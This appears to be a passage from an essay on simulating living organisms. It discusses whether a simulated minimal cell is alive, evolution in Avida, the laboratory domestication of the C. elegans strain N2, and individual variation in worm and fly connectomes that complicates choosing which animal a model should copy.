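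Harnad would count artificial creatures as alive, even if they weren't made of natural materials, as long as they could eat, be eaten and reproduce among natural species. Syn3A shows that a genome designed by people can support a living cell, although its makers transplant such genomes into living cells of a related species rather than starting from lifeless matter.

Harnad (1993) argues in *Artificial Life* that whether something is alive should be easier to settle than whether it feels. Even with a complete and correct physical description of a fly, people could still wonder whether it feels anything. He thinks a similar description of a bacterium would leave no further fact about whether it is alive. If so, disagreement about whether the simulated cell is alive must be about which known differences between a cell and a computer matter for life, not about something hidden inside it.

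That is hard to decide because biologists have only one example of life to generalise from (Rennard, 2004, *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*). Chu and Ho (2007), in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, found neither a convincing case of a living program nor a conclusive argument that life can't be modelled as a computation. The syn3A simulation makes it more plausible that life can be modelled this way, but it isn't an example of a living program.

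Olson also raises the difficulty of saying which object would be alive. He thinks the most defensible answer is a physical thing made from parts of the computer. The 2026 simulation ran chromosome copying on one graphics processor and the rest of the cell on another. On Olson's answer, its organism would be spread over two chips, and there would still be only two chips after it divided. Such an organism would be very unlike a bacterium, though Olson doesn't consider it impossible.

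### Programs that really do evolve

A program can evolve even if it isn't alive. Avida, a research platform that Charles Ofria, Christoph Adami and C. Titus Brown began developing in 1993, contains a population of short programs. Each runs on its own virtual processor and includes instructions for copying itself into new memory. Occasional copying errors produce mutations. Space is limited, so a new copy may overwrite an existing program, and programs that copy themselves faster tend to take over.

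A researcher could instead represent evolution in a spreadsheet. If a mutant doubles 1.14 times for every doubling of the ordinary cells, the ratio of mutants to ordinary cells increases by a factor of 2^0.14, or about 1.10, in each generation. Mutants that start as 1 percent of the population therefore make up half of it after about 47 generations. The spreadsheet can calculate this correctly although nothing in it reproduces. In Avida, the programs copy themselves, the copies inherit changes, and some changes lead to more copies.

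Copying a program produces a real copy, just as a simulated pocket calculator does real addition. Avida's programs therefore evolve in the same basic sense as bacteria, by inherited variation and selection. But they don't build their processors or get their own energy, so someone can accept that they evolve and still deny that they are alive.

Avida also shows how much evolution can depend on chance and circumstances. In 2003, Richard Lenski and three colleagues, including Ofria and Adami, reported an experiment with 50 populations descended from the same program, which could copy itself but do nothing else useful. They gave extra processing time to programs that could perform logical operations. The most difficult operation evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. When the team rewarded only that operation and none of the simpler ones, it didn't evolve in any of 50 other populations.

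### Fixed or free to evolve

The syn3A simulation is closer to the spreadsheet than to Avida. It represents a cell copying its chromosome and dividing, but it has no way for a copying error to give a daughter cell different genes. This hardly matters for a single cell, because individual cells don't evolve and most acquire no new mutation, but it matters for a population. After 300 days, living syn3B had regained most or all of its lost fitness. A simulated population with fixed genes would be no fitter than on the first day, because it couldn't evolve as even the simplest living populations can.

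Modellers could add mutation and selection, and let simulated cells compete as Avida's programs do. The population could then really evolve, but it might evolve differently from the living one, both by chance and because selection would act on errors in the model. In the 2022 model, many proteins whose function is unclear do nothing except use up energy and materials. Simulated cells that lost the genes for these proteins would probably grow faster, so selection would favour the loss. But 30 of these genes are essential, and a living cell that lost one of them would die.

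The looser standard that Sandberg and Bostrom suggested for noisy brains would suit populations too. A simulated population would only have to do something that another tube of syn3B might have done. For example, its fitness should recover at a similar speed, and mutations in *ftsZ* should often spread. Four populations are too few to show how much living populations can vary, so researchers would need to run many more tubes to apply this standard well.

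They would also need a much faster simulation. At six days per cycle, simulating one line of descent for 2,000 generations would take about 33 years, and each test tube held at least 20 million cells.

Even a simulated population that passed would have its own ancestors and its own mutations. It would be a good model of how syn3B can evolve, but it would not be one of the four populations in the experiment, just as a fifth population grown in another test tube would not be. Laboratory worms and flies have also gone on evolving since researchers first collected them, though much more slowly.

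## The laboratory worm and the question of which animal to copy

OpenWorm's first long-term goal was to reproduce the behaviour of the wild-type worm. For most worm biologists, "wild type" means N2, a strain that laboratories have bred since the 1950s. On a dish of bacteria, N2 worms spread out and feed alone, whereas most worms from the wild crowd together at the edge of the food. A simulated worm that fed alone would therefore behave like N2 but unlike most wild worms.

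Every simulation needs a reference organism, which is the individual, strain or composite description it is meant to match. The choice matters because even worms with the same genes differ.

### Eight worms with the same genes

Ankeny (2001), a historian and philosopher of biology, calls the 1986 wiring diagram "a mosaic of the nervous systems of many worms" that White's group presented as a canonical nervous system. The diagram therefore doesn't describe any individual worm. The group had compared genetically identical worms and found essentially the same connections, with minor differences. In *Wormy Logic* (2006), Ankeny adds that the group combined worms partly for practical reasons and partly because they thought they needed to remove what looked like individual differences.

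Those differences turned out to be common. For *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation* (2021), Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues mapped the brains of eight N2 hermaphrodites that had the same genes and were raised in the same conditions. Six were larvae of various ages and two were adults. The team counted two cells as connected if at least one chemical synapse joined them. About 43 percent of the connections in the adult brain were variable, meaning they were missing from some worms and followed no consistent trend with age.

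The variable connections contain only 16 percent of the synapses because they are weak, averaging 1.4 synapses each, compared with 6.6 for the connections that stay stable from birth. The shared pattern therefore makes up 57 percent of the wiring if measured by connections, but 84 percent if measured by synapses. This may be one reason White's group could describe the differences as minor.

Motor neurons vary least in their outputs, and modulatory neurons vary most. Modulatory neurons release chemicals that spread beyond their synapses, so the exact position of those synapses may matter less. Witvliet and colleagues think differences in wiring probably affect behaviour, but they couldn't test this because they were studying dead worms.

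A worm's wiring also changes with age. A newly hatched worm has about 1,300 synapses in its brain and an adult has about 8,000. Some connections strengthen or weaken in the same way in every worm as it grows, so a model of a particular worm also has to specify the age at which the worm was copied. Sex makes a larger difference, since a male has 385 neurons and a hermaphrodite has 302.

### From mushroom compost to the freezer

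L. N. Staniland and Warwick Nicholas isolated the ancestors of N2 from mushroom compost in Bristol in 1951. Ellsworth Dougherty took some of their descendants to California, where from 1956 he kept one stock on agar with the bacterium *E. coli* and another in a liquid without bacteria. In the early 1960s he sent worms to Sydney Brenner, who named his strain N2. *C. elegans outside the Petri dish* points out that researchers fed the worms *E. coli* because many laboratories already had it, not because wild worms live on it.

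Nobody could freeze worms until about 1969, so people had to keep moving them to fresh food, and the worms went on evolving in their new surroundings. The stock kept in liquid survived as a strain called LSJ1, so biologists can compare it with the other line. Weber, De and colleagues (2010), in *Whole Genome Sequencing Highlights Genetic Changes Associated with Laboratory Domestication*, found 1,208 genetic differences between them, of which 877 were changes to a single DNA letter.

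The number of changes gives an estimate of how long the lines were apart. The worm's genome has about 100 million letters, and each letter has a 2.7 in a billion chance of changing per generation. A line therefore picks up about 0.27 new changes per generation, and two separate lines move apart by 0.54:

877 / 0.54 ≈ 1,620 generations

At four days per generation, that is about 18 years, which fits the historical record.

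It is less clear how many of the changes happened in N2. Weber and colleagues compared both strains with worms from Hawaii and Kenya and assigned 472 of the differences to N2's line. *Changes to social feeding behaviors are not sufficient for fitness gains* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2018) puts the number of mutations that spread through the whole strain at only about 100, and the strain's time in the laboratory at 300 to 2,000 generations.

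Weber and colleagues also found 2,038 probable errors in the published N2 genome, at places where most of the N2 worms they checked had the same DNA as LSJ1. A modeller who used the uncorrected sequence would have copied a genome that no worm had.

### One changed receptor

The best-known mutation in N2 changed one amino acid in the neuropeptide receptor encoded by the gene *npr-1*. Wild worms have phenylalanine at position 215, where N2 has valine.

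This small change alters how worms respond to oxygen while they feed. Air contains 21 percent oxygen, but worms with the older receptor prefer about 10 percent while they eat. The bacteria they eat grow thickest at the edge of the patch and use up enough oxygen to lower the level there to about 12 percent. Worms with the older receptor follow the falling oxygen to the edge and crowd together. In N2, the new receptor reduces the activity of a neuron called RMG, which is connected by gap junctions to oxygen-sensing neurons and other neurons. As a result, N2 worms with food respond less to oxygen and stay spread out.

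A second mutation, in a gene called *glb-5*, changes how the oxygen-sensing neurons respond. McGrath, Rockman and colleagues (2009), in *Quantitative Mapping of a Digenic Behavioral Trait Implicates Globin Variation*, found that N2 and a Hawaiian strain respond in opposite ways when oxygen and carbon dioxide change together, and traced the difference to these two genes.

N2's version of *npr-1* must have appeared in the laboratory after the N2 and LSJ1 stocks separated, because LSJ1 comes from the same Bristol worms but has the older version and feeds in groups. Biologists at first took N2's version for a natural variant because twelve strains supposedly collected in the wild also had it and fed alone. Those strains were probably N2 worms that someone had mislabelled or that had contaminated other dishes.

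Zhao and colleagues measured how much the mutations help a worm in the laboratory. They put two strains on the same dish and tracked the proportion of each over several generations. Worms with N2's *npr-1* and the older *glb-5* increased about 1.17 times as fast per generation as worms with the older versions of both. If the new *npr-1* started in 1 percent of the worms, it would reach half of them after

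ln(99) / ln(1.17) ≈ 29 generations

or about four months. N2's version of *glb-5* gave a further advantage of about 10 percent, but only in worms that already had the new *npr-1*.

Feeding alone could plausibly help worms in two ways. People moving worms to a new dish might pick up solitary worms more often, or crowded worms might run short of food. Zhao and colleagues tested both explanations by lowering the oxygen in the air to 10 percent. Worms with the older genes then had no reason to go to the edge and stopped crowding, but N2 kept its full advantage. It also kept its advantage when the bacteria covered the whole dish evenly.

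N2 worms did better because they ate more and reproduced earlier. They also made more sperm, and a hermaphrodite's sperm supply limits how many offspring it can have without a mate. These advantages remained at 10 percent oxygen, so solitary feeding seems to be a side effect of mutations that spread for other reasons. OpenWorm's target includes this side effect, although a worm in a rotting apple would probably behave differently.

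A connectome doesn't show which version of the receptor a worm has. Two worms could have identical wiring but feed in opposite ways, because the receptor changes how RMG behaves, not what it connects to. To turn a model of N2 into a model of a wild worm, modellers would have to change the properties of individual neurons.

### How typical is N2?

According to *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes*, none of the more than 200 wild strains with published genomes has N2's version of the genes *npr-1*, *glb-5* or *nath-10*. In *The laboratory domestication of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Sterken, Snoek and colleagues (2015) conclude that natural strains represent the species' behaviour and physiology better than N2 does.

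For some behaviours, though, N2 is quite ordinary. Polk, Aqil and colleagues (2025), in *Wild strains reveal natural variation in C. elegans avoidance behaviors*, put a drop of repellent in front of worms from 364 wild strains and recorded how many backed away. They chose doses that make about half of N2 worms retreat. With bitter quinine, the share that retreated ranged from about 9 to 90 percent across the wild strains, and the ranges for copper and a detergent were slightly wider. N2 was near the middle each time, with similar numbers of strains on either side.

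A strain's response to one substance explained at most about 8 percent of the variation in responses to another, so a strain that is typical in its response to quinine may be extreme in its response to copper. Since worms have many traits, there may be no strain typical in all of them.

The wild strains also varied in fitness in the laboratory. Zhao and colleagues tested 11 strains that all crowded at the edge of the food. Five were about as fit as N2, four were about as fit as N2 worms with the older genes, and two were much less fit. Anyone who chose to copy a wild worm instead of N2 would therefore still have to choose a strain.

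### What freezing fixes

Freezing stops a stock from evolving, so biologists can thaw N2 worms with the genes the strain had in 1969. But by then the strain had spent 18 years in laboratories, and nobody had frozen the worms from 1951.

Hersch‐González, Cano‐Domínguez and colleagues (2026), in *Life‐History, Stress‐Resistance, and Transcriptomic Variation Among a Mexican Caenorhabditis elegans Isolate*, compared N2 worms from the 1969 stock with modern N2 and a strain they had recently collected in Mexico City. Both kinds of N2 fed alone, as expected, since the change to *npr-1* happened before 1969. The Mexican worms fed in groups.

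| | N2 frozen in 1969 | Modern N2 | Mexico City strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of offspring | 264 | 282 | 204 |
| Time until half died at 35°C | 6.5 hours | 7.5 hours | 7.5 hours |
| Time until half died in the weedkiller paraquat | 7.8 hours | 6.6 hours | 4.7 hours |
| Feeding | Alone | Alone | In groups |

Gene activity in the 1969 worms was closer to that of the Mexican worms than to that of modern N2, which is surprising because the two N2 stocks should have nearly the same DNA. Small differences in timing might explain part of this. When Zhao and colleagues compared worms with old and new versions of the two genes, they found hundreds of differences in gene activity that seemed to arise because one group made sperm about two hours earlier.

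Thawed worms also start evolving again. A line bred continuously in a laboratory gains about 27 single-letter changes over 100 generations, which take roughly a year. The name "N2" therefore fully identifies a strain only if it comes with a date and a source. Witvliet and colleagues, for example, report that their worms were within a few generations of a stock they obtained in 2001.

Freezing a stock doesn't fix anyone's wiring either. Each worm that grows from it will have its own set of variable connections.

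### Flies with the same name

Most fly laboratories breed their stocks continuously, so two stocks with the same name can become genetically different. Colomb and Brembs (2015), in *Sub-strains of Drosophila Canton-S differ markedly in their locomotor behavior*, collected five stocks of Canton-S, one of the FlyWire fly's two parent strains. They watched flies walk between two black stripes that the flies could see but not reach. On twelve measures of walking, the stocks fell into three groups, which differed most in how directly the flies headed for the stripes. Colomb and Brembs think these differences probably arose by chance, because a few flies with unrepresentative genes can found a whole stock.

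*Genomic signatures of domestication on neurogenetic genes in Drosophila melanogaster* reports that flies from both parent strains are less active than wild-caught flies and respond less to their neighbours, so low activity in an emulation of the FlyWire fly might be a sign of accuracy.

Flies with nearly the same genes still differ as individuals. In 2020, Gerit Linneweber and colleagues used the same two-stripe test and found that some flies walked almost straight between the stripes while others wandered, and that each fly kept its style for weeks. The difference correlated with the wiring of a group of visual neurons, which varies by chance as the brain develops. Flies with less symmetrical wiring between the left and right sides walked straighter. In the fly, unlike in the worm, there is evidence that wiring differences between similar animals predict differences in behavior.

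Published fly connectomes also differ. Each side of the FlyWire brain has about 2,600 Kenyon cells, neurons involved in learning about smells. An earlier map of part of another female's brain has about 1,900 on the side it covers. Strong connections are mostly the same in both flies, but many weak ones are not. In the comparison with the male fly, 262 types of neuron were found only in his brain and 69 only in the female's. Shiu's brain model and the fly rig are models of different sexes as well as different individuals.

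### Types and populations

In 1959, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr contrasted two ways of thinking about such differences. A typologist believes that each species has a true form and that individuals are imperfect examples of it. A population thinker believes that only the varying individuals are real, and that the average is an abstraction. Mayr credited Darwin with replacing the first view with the second, since natural selection requires individuals to differ.

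White's group seems to have thought like typologists when they removed individual differences to get a canonical worm, though they didn't need to believe in a perfect worm to do so. The philosopher Alan Love, in a paper listed on PhilArchive, suggests treating typology as a way of classifying things for research instead of as a theory about essences. A canonical diagram can be useful in the way an anatomy textbook is useful to surgeons, even though no patient looks exactly like the drawings.

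Ankeny describes the standard worm as the result of two idealisations. Biologists first choose a strain as the wild type, which may be neither common nor normal and is sometimes just the first one studied. They then combine observations of several worms from that strain into what she calls a descriptive model, such as the wiring diagram. Researchers can compare other worms with this model to find what is unusual about them. The model works well for that purpose, but using it as the blueprint for a simulated worm that has to crawl is a different purpose.

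Michael Ghiselin in 1974 and David Hull in 1978 went further than Mayr. They argued that a species is a single individual, spread over many places and generations, with a beginning and an end, rather than a kind of thing, as gold is. Organisms, in their view, are parts of a species much as cells are parts of a body. If they are right, a perfect simulation of one worm is no more a copy of the species than a perfect simulation of one skin cell is a copy of a person. Copying the species would mean simulating a population, including how its members vary and how they change over time.

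That seems too demanding for most purposes, because biologists routinely learn about species from a few animals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), Arnon Levy and Adrian Currie explain this by treating laboratory organisms as specimens, or samples from a larger population. How far a finding extends to other animals depends on what else biologists know, such as how closely the animals are related. An accurate simulation of one worm could likewise teach us about worms in general, but somebody would have to check each conclusion against other worms.

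### Four things a model could copy

Modellers could aim at one animal at one moment, a strain, an average or a distribution. Each of these permits a different test.

| Target | What the model should do | What would show that it had failed |
|---|---|---|
| One animal at one moment | Match its original better than it matches other animals | It resembles the original's sisters just as closely |
| A strain, with a date and source | Behave as some member of that stock might | Observers can pick it out from the living animals |
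| An average | Match the mean of many measurements | The means differ |
| A distribution | Produce many simulated animals that vary as real ones do | The simulated animals are too alike, or combine traits that never occur together |

A blind matching test would be a good way to check whether models reproduce the differences between individuals. Experimenters could record the habits of ten flies, scan all ten, and ask someone who doesn't know which model came from which fly to match them by behaviour alone. Matching all ten correctly by luck would be very unlikely, since there are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to pair them. As with Kaufman's test of learned memories, success would show that the models resemble their originals, but would leave open whether any model is numerically the same animal.

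The flies would need distinctive habits. The female that usually turned right in the Y-shaped maze had one, so a model of her that turned right half the time would fail. But plenty of other flies might share that preference, so it would take several such habits to identify her. The model should also have no experiences of its own before the test, because they would make it differ from the original fly for reasons unrelated to the scan.

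A model of a strain doesn't need to reproduce any of these individual habits. It suits research on how a typical N2 worm crawls or finds food, and most existing worm models aim for something like it. The test for a strain model is easier to pass than the test for a model of one worm, but passing it can't support a claim to have uploaded any particular worm.

Averages can hide how individual worms behave. If half of N2 worms back away from quinine, each worm might back away half the time, or half the worms might always back away and the rest never. Polk and colleagues tested each worm only once, so their results fit either possibility. A simulated worm that backed away half the time would match the average in both cases, but in the second case no living worm would behave like it.

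To a population thinker, only a distribution of worms would capture the species. A single simulated worm has no spread, so it can't be tested against this standard. Modellers would need hundreds of simulated worms, with the right combinations of traits as well as the right range for each trait. For example, strains that are very sensitive to quinine should usually not be equally sensitive to copper. OpenWorm's aim of building a family of worm models, rather than one definitive worm, comes closest to this. This target would also take by far the most work, because mapping eight worms isn't enough to measure a distribution.

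### Combining two worms that work

Suppose that touching a worm's head excites a sensory neuron, S, and that the signal has to reach a motor neuron, M, for the worm to back away. The signal travels through a neuron called X in worm A and through one called Y in worm B. X and Y each fire only if they receive an input of at least 8. M needs an input of 10, and an input of 20 makes the muscle contract far too hard. The numbers are made up.

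| Circuit | S to X | X to M | S to Y | Y to M | Input to M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Worm B | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average of both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| First half from A, second half from B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Every connection in either worm | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Only the connections they share | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both worms back away normally, but none of the four combinations does. In the average, X and Y receive only 5 each and never fire. If the first half of the circuit comes from A and the second half from B, X fires but has no connection to M. Including every connection doubles the response, and including only shared connections removes it.

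Real worms are probably more forgiving. Most of the variable connections that Witvliet and colleagues found are weak, and the main routes from sensation to movement seem to be shared. A mosaic like the 1986 diagram may therefore be good enough to simulate crawling. A mosaic of cell properties is riskier, because these can vary several-fold between healthy animals, as they do in the crab's stomach circuit.

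Marder (2023), in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, describes a case in which averaging failed for a single model neuron. Her group generated 2,000 versions of the neuron with different strengths for its ion channels. In 164 of them, each burst of activity consisted of one spike followed by a plateau. A neuron built from the average channel strengths of those 164 fired three spikes per burst. The channel strengths balanced one another in different ways across the 164 versions, and the average didn't preserve that balance.

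Averaging could also mislead modellers about Linneweber's flies. If the left side has more of the wiring in some flies and the right side has more in others, the average brain will be nearly symmetrical. But flies with symmetrical wiring wander the most, so a model of the average brain might walk like one of the most extreme flies.

### Scanning one animal

The obvious reply is to scan and copy a single animal. Its connections and cells must work together, because the animal was alive and walking. This is a good reason to prefer FlyWire's single fly to a map pieced together from several animals. New worm maps, such as those of Witvliet and colleagues, also come from one animal each.

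However, a scan of one animal doesn't provide everything a model needs, so modellers fill the gaps with measurements from others, and the model is again a composite. Shiu's brain model has one fly's wiring, but its thresholds and timing come from earlier studies of other flies, and Eon then attached it to a body based on yet another fly. If the FlyWire fly's neurons had compensated for some oddity in her wiring, as the crabs' cells compensate for their synapses, the borrowed values would have removed that compensation. To avoid the problem completely, researchers would have to measure the wiring, cells and behaviour of the same animal. They can record behaviour before the scan, as the fly in the maze shows, but nobody can yet measure the electrical properties of every neuron in a fly and then map its brain.

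One scan also can't show which features are typical of the species and which are peculiar to that animal. Suppose a model of a single worm relies on a connection made by a single synapse. That connection might be typical of the species or a quirk that most worms lack. Modellers could find out by scanning more worms, but then they would be studying a distribution again.

A copy meant to preserve a particular animal has to include its quirks, and it's still unclear whether any copy could be that animal. Understanding the species takes more than one scan. Even a perfect emulation of the FlyWire fly, which was female, would lack the types of neuron that only males have, so it couldn't show how a male fly's brain controls courtship.
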